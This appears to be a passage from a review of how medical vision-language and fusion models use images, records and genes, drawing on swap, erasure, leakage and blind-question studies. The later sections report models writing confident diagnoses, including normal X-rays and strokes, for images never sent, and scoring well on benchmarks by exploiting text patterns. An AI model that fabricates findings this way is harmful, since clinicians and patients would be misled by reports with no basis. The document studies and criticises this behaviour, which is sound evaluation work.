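A model's confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% for those that didn't. Qwen's averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. Part of this gap is expected, because less confident answers are easier to change. But a clinician would be mistaken to treat high confidence as a sign that the model had found the disease in the right place.

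### Comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists answered the same question as the eight models for 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The models that use the image detected 73% to 95% of the findings, compared with 86% and 90% for the radiologists, but these models raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did.

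The comparison was not entirely equal, because the radiologists saw images of 512 by 512 pixels and the models saw 224 by 224. The labels came from reports, so some of the radiologists' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels.

The radiologists also read the X-rays with the marked region covered. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%, so by this measure they were not obviously less dependent on the marked region than the radiologists. The radiologists had instructions to give their best judgment from the rest of the image, so their low rates are further evidence that the rectangles left useful signs visible.

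Every patient in a separate set of 80 cases had the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers Yes, was correct in all 79 cases it answered, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The researchers chose these cases partly based on the models' answers, so the scores don't represent ordinary practice. But they illustrate how a test without healthy patients can make a model that ignores the image look better than a specialist.

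### Swaps and erased lesions in closed models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, partly because their analysis of confidence needed the probability of each answer. The swaps need only the answers, so an auditor can also use them on closed models.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct, leaving the text unchanged. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5 and from 80.8% to 47.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models had learned brittle associations between images and answers. But GPT-5 still switched to the new correct answer about half the time, so the image had a considerable effect.

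Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder. A second test that swapped in another image with the original diagnosis would have helped measure this. In Restrepo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 hardly responded to the wrong X-ray, but there it also had text from the patient's record.

Swapping the whole image changes the patient, the anatomy and the equipment as well as the disease. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing a replacement that looks similar to the original but has a different correct answer.

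Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, instead keeps the patient and erases the lesion. Software fills the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, it makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and leaves the lesion intact. The measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share of cases denied or referred after erasing the lesion − share denied or referred after the control edit

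A case is denied if the model reports that the finding is absent, and referred if the model passes it to a doctor. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, show why the control is essential. The model reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, an excellent result on its own, but it answered correctly in only 14.4% of the cases where the lesion was still there. Its gap was 14.6 points.

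Gurram applied the test to nine closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 219 images with lesions included colonoscopy images, breast ultrasounds, brain MRIs and chest X-rays. The models' gaps ranged from 27 to 47 points, so they used the image, but they still reported 41% to 62% of the lesions that the software had supposedly erased.

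Many of those reports may have been reasonable, because the erasures may have left other signs of disease, such as swelling around a tumour. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The models reported findings in only 9% to 31% of unedited healthy images, which also fits this explanation.

The colonoscopy results are stronger evidence of a problem. The physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked, but the closed models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

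These tests all use questions with a short, fixed set of answers. A written report is harder to test because it contains many claims. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes splitting a model's response into phrases and locating the part of the image that each one describes. The method then disrupts that part and runs the same prompt again. It needs accurate locations but no reference report. If it can't find a region for a phrase, it disrupts the whole image.

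A detailed description of an image does not prove that the model used the image to reach its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a model trained to reason about images through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Depending on the benchmark, 31% to 55% of the model's responses described visual details even though the answer stayed the same when the image changed.

### Questions about absent findings and confusable images

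Another way to catch a model that always says Yes is to keep the image and change the question. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbMed, a benchmark of 57,132 questions about 6,303 medical images. It pairs a question about something the image shows with one about something it doesn't, such as a finding the patient doesn't have or the wrong location for a real one. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a constant answer scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

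GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but only 55.6% of the pairs. Much of that drop comes from requiring both answers in a pair to be right. If its errors on the two questions were independent, it would get about 0.763 × 0.763 = 58% of the pairs right. LLaVA-v1, an early open model, shows bias more clearly. It answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, which would give about 31% of the pairs if its errors were independent, but it got only 19.3%, so it must often have given the same answer to both questions.

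A correct No on ProbMed doesn't prove that the model used the image. Yan and colleagues chose the absent items at random, so a model could reject some of them because they are rare or don't fit the body part in the question. A model with good medical knowledge might therefore do fairly well without the image.

In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) avoided this by asking the same question about two images with different correct answers. Their benchmark has 176 pairs of radiology images, and each question has two answer options. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer for both images unless it answers at random, so it can get a pair right only by chance. They chose pairs that a general image encoder represents differently but that BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and captions, represents almost identically. A radiologist then checked and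 revised the questions.

Nearly all of the 13 models got both answers right for fewer than 25% of the pairs, the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 18.8% and LLaVA-Med 1.1%. These are older models, and the benchmark deliberately uses images that encoders tend to confuse, so the scores don't measure how often a model would ignore an ordinary scan. A low score could also mean that the encoder lost the relevant detail before the language model received it.

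Comparing scores with random guessing can also hide important differences between models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 19.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.5%, both fairly close to chance. But Sepehri and colleagues also report that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer for both images in 58.5% of pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 67.0%. When its answers differed, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about both images roughly half the time, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer less often, but when it did, it was right about both images about nine times in ten.

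## What happens when records, scans and genes are combined

Researchers have run few swap tests on fusion models. They usually compare a fusion model's score with those of single-input models, which is weaker evidence of what the fusion model relies on.

### Intensive care records and chest X-rays

Yin and colleagues used MIMIC data to compare 14 fusion methods with two records-only models and one X-ray-only model. The records consisted mainly of hourly vital signs and other bedside measurements from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. The image was the latest frontal X-ray before the prediction. The main comparison covered 7,149 stays that had both records and an X-ray.

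One task was to predict which of 25 conditions appeared in a patient's diagnosis codes. The better records-only model reached an AUROC of 0.724, the X-ray model 0.668 and the best fusion model 0.742. For predicting death in hospital, the figures were 0.821, 0.688 and 0.851. Fusion barely improved predictions of how much longer patients would stay. Many of the gains on the 25 conditions were statistically significant, but those on the other two tasks often weren't.

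The result from the best of 14 fusion methods overstates the usual benefit. The median method scored 0.734 on the conditions and 0.833 on deaths, a gain of about 0.01 on each task.

The benefit varied much more between conditions. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The score expected from random guessing equals the share of all patients who have the condition, so scores are comparable only within a row.

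| Condition | Better records-only model | X-ray model | Best fusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.694 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.406 |
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.576 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.601 | 0.215 | 0.608 |
| Diabetes without complications | 0.388 | 0.269 | 0.385 |

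The X-ray model beat both records-only models on five of the 25 conditions. Its largest lead was on conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical signals. Pacemakers may explain much of this lead, because they treat some of these disorders and are easy to see on an X-ray. If so, the model was detecting treatment for a known disease and might not recognize an untreated case.

Two fusion methods, HEALNet and UMSE, scored only 0.461 and 0.238 on conduction disorders, far below the score for X-rays alone. But both did well on diabetes with complications, for which the records are much more informative, and UMSE had the best score of all. This suggests that they relied on the records and made too little use of the evidence in the X-rays. Their average scores across all conditions would not show this.

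Yin and colleagues also ranked all 17 models on each condition. InfoReg and AUG, which both adjust training to help the weaker input, had the best average ranks (4.6 and 4.8). A simple baseline that joined the two encoders' vectors averaged 6.0, and the better records-only model averaged 9.4. Six of the 14 fusion methods ranked below that records-only model.

The researchers conclude that interactions between the records and the X-ray matter clinically. Their ranking supports adjusting training more than it supports elaborate fusion designs, because InfoReg and AUG have fairly simple designs. On the 25 conditions, the simple baseline's AUPRC was 0.489, compared with 0.495 for InfoReg. The gap was larger for deaths (0.433, compared with 0.481 for the best method), so interactions may matter more on that task.

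### Missing X-rays and unequal errors

About three-quarters of the 26,947 stays in the full cohort had no X-ray. In this cohort, the better records-only model reached an AUROC of 0.867 for predicting death, and the median fusion method reached 0.869. The typical gain from fusion fell from about 0.012 to 0.002.

Yin and colleagues attribute the decline to stronger dominance by the records. With X-rays in only a quarter of the training cases, most updates come from the records and the image branch learns little. But the gain would shrink even if the models used every available X-ray equally well, because only a quarter of patients could benefit. Scores for just the patients with X-rays would help separate these explanations.

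A second experiment supports their account better. As the share of missing X-rays rose from 0% to 80%, InfoReg and AUG lost performance more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care. The latter two are designed to handle missing inputs, but neither corrects for imbalance between inputs.

Every fusion model also had a larger gap in AUPRC between racial groups than the records-only model did. Some of that gap could reflect differences in how common the conditions are in each group, since AUPRC depends on prevalence. The gaps in sensitivity are easier to interpret, and in almost every model they were larger than the gaps in false-positive rates. The main inequality was therefore that models missed more cases in some groups than in others.

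### A better records-only model leaves less to gain

How much an X-ray appears to improve a model also depends on how well researchers train that model. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) predicted death in hospital from 6,215 MIMIC stays. They compared MedFuse, an existing fusion model, with MedCertAIn, which has the same basic structure but whose training encourages uncertainty about corrupted inputs and about patients whose records and X-ray seem not to match.

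| AUROC | Records | X-ray | Both | Gain over records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.760 | 0.615 | 0.819 | 0.059 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.835 | 0.010 |

The new training method raised the records-only score to 0.825, slightly above MedFuse's score with both records and X-rays. Much of MedFuse's apparent gain from adding X-rays may therefore have come from comparing it with a poorly trained records-only model.

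The X-ray was more useful for judging which predictions to trust. The researchers removed each model's least certain predictions, calculated AUROC for the rest, and averaged the results over many cut-offs. This score was 0.807 for the records-only version of MedCertAIn and 0.857 for the fusion version.

That comparison slightly favours fusion, because the fusion version also trained on the mismatched patients. A fusion version trained only with corrupted inputs, as the records-only version was, scored 0.841. Its ordinary AUROC was 0.832, just 0.007 above the records-only version. A second input can improve a model's confidence much more than its ranking of patients, as in the invented example with a laboratory test and a scan.

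### A lookup table that matched the best model

Yin et al. and Lechuga López et al. kept all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (Bui, Tran et al., 2026) shows what can happen without this precaution.

One audit covered a published MIMIC dataset of 29,083 X-rays from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight diagnoses. Each patient had one set of labels and one set of 11 record values, such as age, heart rate and blood counts. The dataset repeated both sets for all of that patient's X-rays, even those from admissions years apart. Only 152 combinations of record values belonged to more than one patient, so the values identified almost every patient.

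When the researchers split the data by X-ray, 78% of test X-rays had an exact match for their record values in the training data. A lookup table that found a match and copied its labels had an F2 score of 0.788, almost the same as the best trained model's 0.791. F2 combines precision and sensitivity, with more weight on sensitivity. Calling every case positive gives a score of 0.282.

The records-only model's score fell to 0.280 when no patient appeared in both the training and test data. On the original split, it had scored 0.942 for patients who also appeared in the training data and 0.227 for those who didn't. Scores also depended on the classifier. Without oversampling or other corrections for rare diagnoses, a method based on deep decision trees, which can memorize exact combinations of values, scored 0.793 on the original split, while logistic regression, which can't do this as easily,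 scored 0.313. With patients kept separate, logistic regression did slightly better than the trees.

Only 36% of the X-rays had labels from the same hospital admission. The labels came from a keyword search of diagnosis codes. The search counted cancer in any organ as lung cancer, and its most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis without a current fracture. Bui and colleagues corrected the labels and repeated the comparison with RAD-DINO, a stronger image encoder than the original.

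| F2 score | Records | X-ray | Both | Every case positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split and labels | 0.791 | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.282 |
| Patients separate, original labels | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| Patients separate, corrected labels, RAD-DINO | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| Same, with earlier diagnoses as the records | 0.371 | 0.240 | 0.384 | 0.186 |

The dominant input therefore changed from the records to the X-ray, then back to the records once they included the patient's earlier diagnoses. An ablation on the original split would have correctly shown strong reliance on the records, but not that they served mainly to identify patients.

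Earlier diagnoses are legitimate evidence because a doctor would know them when ordering the X-ray, but they are most useful for chronic conditions. A simple rule that repeated any diagnosis from an earlier admission worked well for cancer and arthritis, but for pneumonia it scored 0.272, far below the 0.690 from calling every case positive.

It is less clear whether the X-ray adds anything to this history. The RAD-DINO encoder raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.762, but its developers had trained it on 96.6% of the same X-rays, though without these labels. An encoder that had not been trained on the images produced no significant improvement.

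Results differed again with labels from radiology reports: the X-ray reached an AUROC of 0.722 and the original record values reached 0.580. Splitting the data by X-ray hardly inflated the scores, probably because each X-ray had its own labels, so a match in the records no longer revealed them.

### Pulmonary embolism

Two studies of INSPECT, the collection of chest CT scans and health records, reached opposite results about whether the scans or the records contributed more to predictions. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* used fixed encoders to convert each scan into a vector and simple classifiers to predict embolism and seven later outcomes. Adding the records raised AUROC by at most 0.003 in most tests. The exception was a gain of 0.017 for predicting readmission with the BiomedCLIP encoder.

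The study concludes that fusion can't make up for a weak image encoder. The records might also have been largely redundant, or converting them into a structured table might have discarded useful details. The models missed 63% to 80% of positive cases among patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90.

In *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four compact vision-language models on the same eight tasks without further training. They gave the models a grid of CT slices and a text summary of the records, then withheld each input in turn. For diagnosing embolism, Google's Gemma4 E4B reached an AUROC of 0.958 from the records alone, 0.496 from the CT alone and 0.968 from both.

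CT is the main test for embolism, so the near-chance score probably means the model reads a grid of slices poorly. The score of 0.958 from the records is more surprising, because Xue and colleagues withheld the radiology reports and included only information dated before the scan. If the records alone could identify embolism that well, most of these patients would have had little need for a CT. One possible explanation is leakage, which could occur if the hospital dated a visit's diagnosis codes to the start of the visit.

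Across eight tasks, Gemma4 E4B's average AUROC was 0.500 with the CT alone, 0.662 with the records alone and 0.689 with both. The CT might help only in combination with the records. But replacing the scan with a blank placeholder could also have changed how the model expressed its confidence, which the researchers used to calculate AUROC. When they added four worked examples to the prompt, the gain from the CT shrank from 0.028 to 0.012. Replacing the scan with another patient's CT would be a better test than using a blank placeholder.

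Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and the compact version of MedGemma answered No to almost every question, so neither had a dominant input in any useful sense. With both the CT and the records, they were right about 88% of the time because most patients did not have the outcome in question, but their AUROC was about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

### Respiratory failure

In *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) found a clearer benefit from X-rays. Their models predicted which intensive care patients would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. They trained the models on 17,167 hospital encounters at UC San Diego Health and tested them on another 4,292.

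The records-only model reached an AUROC of 0.757 and the X-ray-only model 0.711. Attention-based fusion raised the score to 0.776, while a gated design reached 0.833. The gate computes a value g between 0 and 1 for each patient, based on both inputs, and combines them as

combined vector = (1 − g) · records vector + g · X-ray vector

The gain over the records alone was four times as large with the gate (0.076) as with attention (0.019). A researcher who had tried only attention might have concluded that the X-ray added little.

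Lu and Nemati then tested the gated model on new patients between October 2024 and May 2025. It reached an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.752 for Vent.io, an existing records-only model. The published rates correspond to 23 cases that led to ventilation and 166 that didn't. Vent.io detected 17 of the 23 and raised 105 false alarms, while the gated model detected nine and raised 28.

The gated model's higher AUROC means that it generally ranked patients better, and it would have detected more cases with a lower cut-off. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs beforehand to detect about 60% of cases, but the gated model detected 39% and Vent.io detected 74%. A hospital using the gated model at its chosen cut-off would have fewer false alarms than with the records alone, but would miss more patients.

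The evidence is still limited, since the models' sensitivity is based on 23 cases and one case changes it by more than four percentage points. The study also excluded patients without a recent X-ray. Physicians identified only three of 14 patients who later needed a ventilator, but the comparison with the models is uncertain because the number of cases differs.

### Survival in cancer

Survival studies usually report the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who dies first. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance, as with AUROC. In some studies, the model predicts worsening of the disease instead of death.

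*A Multimodal Foundation Model to Enhance Generalizability and Data Efficiency* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MICE, a model that combines microscope slides, written reports and gene expression. In TCGA's breast cancer patients, gene expression was the best single source, scoring 0.691 compared with 0.644 for slides and 0.589 for reports, and MICE scored 0.733.

Averaged over 18 cancer types, genes scored only slightly higher than slides (0.640 versus 0.638). Reports scored 0.598, and MICE reached 0.710. Genes had the highest single-input score in eight cancers, slides in seven and reports in three.

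The fusion model MICE did not always rely most on the input that scored best on its own. Zhou and colleagues used a Shapley-based method to estimate how much each input contributed to MICE's predictions. Reports contributed most in colorectal cancer and lung adenocarcinoma, although they had the lowest single-input score in both. Slides contributed most in squamous lung cancer, where they had the lowest single-input score. These scores have wide confidence intervals, so their order is uncertain. Even so, single-input scores are poor evidence of which input a fusion model relies on.

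In brain cancer, the model using slides alone scored 0.724 and the one using genes alone scored 0.709. This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' estimate that only the genomic data had clearly useful information about survival in lower-grade glioma. But the brain cancer group in MICE also included glioblastoma, which is much deadlier and often looks different under a microscope. A slide model could score well on the combined group largely by distinguishing glioblastoma from lower-grade glioma.

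*PS3* (Raza, Azam and colleagues, 2025) combined reports, slides and gene data for six TCGA cancers. The combined model scored 0.699, compared with 0.652 for the best model using only genes, 0.623 for slides and 0.615 for reports. Its score fell to 0.644 without the genes and 0.653 without the reports, but only to 0.687 without the slides.

The slides are informative on their own, so the small drop is plausibly due to redundancy. A pathologist writes the report after examining the tissue, so the report may already describe much of what the model could learn from the slide. However, the developers tested their own model, and independent audits of how survival models use slides, for example by swapping slides between patients, seem to be lacking.

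Simple clinical variables sometimes do as well as these complex inputs, especially if they include cancer stage. Raza and colleagues' clinical baseline used only age, sex and tumour grade, and scored 0.561. *TopoHyperClinicalGraph* (2026) used age, sex, overall stage and separate categories for the main tumour and lymph nodes. In three of four TCGA cancers, the C-index for these five variables came within 0.007 of that for slides. Adding the variables to the slides raised the C-index by only 0.002 to 0.020. In three groups of patients from another US collection, CPTAC, the variables alone beat the fusion model.

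*A Multimodal Dataset for Survival Prediction in Resected Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026) also found that clinical variables did better than fusion, using one hospital's own patients. A standard survival regression with seven clinical variables scored 0.649, while the fused neural model scored 0.619. When the researchers converted the seven variables to text and passed them through the CONCH encoder, the regression scored 0.562. A fusion model can therefore lose useful clinical information before it combines the inputs.

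Adding clinical data doesn't always help. In *HGASurv* (2026), models that added it beat the best existing combination of slides and genes for endometrial cancer, but not for bladder or brain cancer. Many studies don't make this comparison. The systematic review *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (2025) found only 15 models that combined clinical data with slides and molecular data.

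### Comparing the datasets

The table lists the main results as AUROC scores, except in the TCGA rows, which use the C-index. Most entries for the dominant modality are provisional because they are inferred from single-input scores. The last column shows whether researchers removed or replaced an input in a finished fusion model.

| Dataset and task | Study | Each modality alone | Fused | Probable dominant modality | Removal test |
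|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, 25 conditions | Yin and colleagues | Records 0.724, X-ray 0.668 | 0.742 | Records overall, X-ray for some conditions | Partial (varied the share of missing X-rays) |
| MIMIC, death in hospital | Yin and colleagues | Records 0.821, X-ray 0.688 | 0.851 | Records | No |
| MIMIC, death in hospital (MedFuse) | Lechuga López and colleagues | Records 0.760, X-ray 0.615 | 0.819 | Records | No |
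| MIMIC, death in hospital (MedCertAIn) | Lechuga López and colleagues | Records 0.825, X-ray 0.632 | 0.835 | Records | No |
| MIMIC, eight diagnoses, original split and labels | Bui and colleagues | Records 0.960, X-ray 0.569 | 0.834 | Records, through leakage | No |
| MIMIC, eight diagnoses, patients separate and labels corrected | Bui and colleagues | Records 0.578, X-ray 0.677 | 0.683 | X-ray | No |
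| INSPECT, embolism (Gemma4 E4B) | Xue and colleagues | Records 0.958, CT 0.496 | 0.968 | Records | Yes |
| UC San Diego, ventilation within 24 hours | Lu and Nemati | Records 0.757, X-ray 0.711 | 0.833 | Records | No |
| TCGA, 18 cancers | Zhou and colleagues | Genes 0.640, slides 0.638, reports 0.598 | 0.710 | Varies by cancer | No (estimated contributions) |
| TCGA, six cancers | Raza and colleagues | Genes 0.652, slides 0.623, reports 0.615 | 0.699 | Genes | No (compared two-input versions) |

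The dominant modality depends on the task and the source of the labels. Records predicted death better than X-rays did, but X-rays were better for some heart and lung conditions. In Bui and colleagues' audit, the X-ray seemed useless at first but became more informative than the original record values when the split, labels and encoder changed. The INSPECT results also show that two kinds of model can depend on different inputs from the same patients.

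A small gain from fusion could reflect any of the four situations described earlier: an uninformative input, a redundant one, neglected evidence, or an unreliable cue in the dominant input. These datasets contain a plausible example of each. X-rays probably add little information about diabetes, and slides may repeat what the pathology report describes. At UC San Diego, attention-based fusion left out useful evidence that the gated model used. In the original split of the audited MIMIC data, the records were an unreliable cue because they identified patients who were also in the training data.

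Even a removal test may not show whether a model relied on genuine risk factors or a leaked diagnosis. When Xue and colleagues withheld the records, Gemma4 E4B could no longer detect embolism, but someone would have to examine the records to find out which of the two it had been using.

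## Answering medical image questions without the image

The simplest removal test for a vision-language model is to ask about an image without attaching one. A radiologist would ask for the scan, but *Mirage* (March 2026), a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, found that leading models usually answered anyway. Many replies described the missing image in detail.

The researchers call such a reply a mirage. In a mirage, the model makes up the entire X-ray, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it might add a false detail to a real one.

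### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and licence plates. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. They sent the questions without further instructions, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

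Average rates were above 60% for all the models, which included GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists the study's rates as 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluation prompts do, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

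Some replies would look normal in a patient's record. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of a missing brain scan. Asked which tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with convincing microscopic details.

A judge that reads only the reply could miscount mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave GPT-4o mini the same judging instructions and compared its labels with human labels for 420 replies. The model counted too many mirages overall, mainly because it misjudged replies about a wrong image, but it agreed well with the human labels for blank images. The Phantom-0 rates are therefore probably close to correct, although this check used a different judge and black images instead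 of missing ones.

Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' chat applications than in the programming interfaces that developers use. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rate in the applications again. Hospital software might add a line like that automatically, and if the upload then failed, the model could return a report on a scan it never received.

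### Urgent diagnoses from missing images

In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five missing images: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, changing only the random seed. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent responses, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

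The model was told in the prompt that one image was attached and was asked for a final diagnosis, so it is less surprising that it named a disease. The test also covered only one model, and its rates have no natural baseline, since a pathology slide, for instance, usually exists because a doctor thought the tissue looked suspicious.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model in effect fills in the image that the question makes most likely. Medical images in training data often show something noteworthy, so the imagined image tends to show disease. This would explain the skew toward disease, but the diagnosis would still have no connection to the patient. GPT-5 made the opposite error when it reported a normal chest X-ray, which could be more dangerous because a normal result rarely leads to further tests.

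### How much of a benchmark score survives

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. The prompts still referred to an image when there was none. The researchers then calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

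This ratio does not correct for random guessing. If a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and 60% without it, its mirage score is 75%. Random guessing would get 50% right, so the model scores 30 points above chance with the image and 10 points above chance without it, a ratio of 33%. If the model guessed randomly whenever it had no image, its mirage score would still be 62.5%. The problem is greatest for VQA-RAD, because the version in the study had only yes-or-no questions.

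Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to make the correction for two medical benchmarks. Both have five answer options, so random guessing would score about 20%. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has specialist-level questions with clinical images. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
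|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| **MedXpertQA-MM** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, so the main finding holds for them. Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. It may have relied more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more questions when they were missing.

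The counts for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% without images, and images added 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the figures were 38% and 40 points. The counts may come from a separate run. The claim is not very informative for yes-or-no questions, because guessing alone gets 50% and images can add at most another 50 points.

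### Silent removal and an instruction to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, removing the image without telling the model gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

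Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model answers as though it has an image, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is told to guess without one. That is possible, but the extra instruction also asked the model to write down its reason, and a model told that evidence is missing may be more likely to decline to answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe the mechanism directly.

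Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that it had learned something about the benchmarks in training, although the name could also have helped by indicating what kind of question to expect.

A designer who relies on telling models to guess will miss some questions that they can answer without the image. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues therefore did not tell their models that the image was missing in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026).

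### A text model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then took a small language model that could not process images, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark. On ReXVQA's private test set, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba had released the original model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

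This result is strong evidence against using ReXVQA scores to measure how well a model reads X-rays, but much weaker evidence about how other models answer the questions. The text model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, from which it could learn patterns such as what sort of wrong options tend to accompany a right one. A radiologist who has never seen the benchmark can't know these patterns, and a general-purpose model may not have learned them either.

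Ahmed and colleagues provide more direct evidence that general-purpose models can also answer many ReXVQA questions from the text alone. They gave 500 of the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without training them on the benchmark. Average accuracy was 61% without the X-ray and 74% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

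### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for fixing existing benchmarks. An evaluator first runs every model in the comparison without images, then deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The evaluator then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

The table shows the results for three models. The third column gives the share of questions that would remain if all three models had guessed at random. The last three columns give accuracy with images before and after the deletions.

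| Benchmark | Questions kept | Kept with random guessers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 51% | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 51% | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 42% | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

On a question with five options, a random guesser is wrong 80% of the time, and three independent guessers are all wrong 0.8³ = 51% of the time. B-Clean would therefore delete 49% of the questions even if none of them contained a clue. Ahmed and colleagues found the same problem when they applied the rule to five models: it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would have led it to flag 70%. The rate was lower with the models partly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of all the questions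 it was asked without images.

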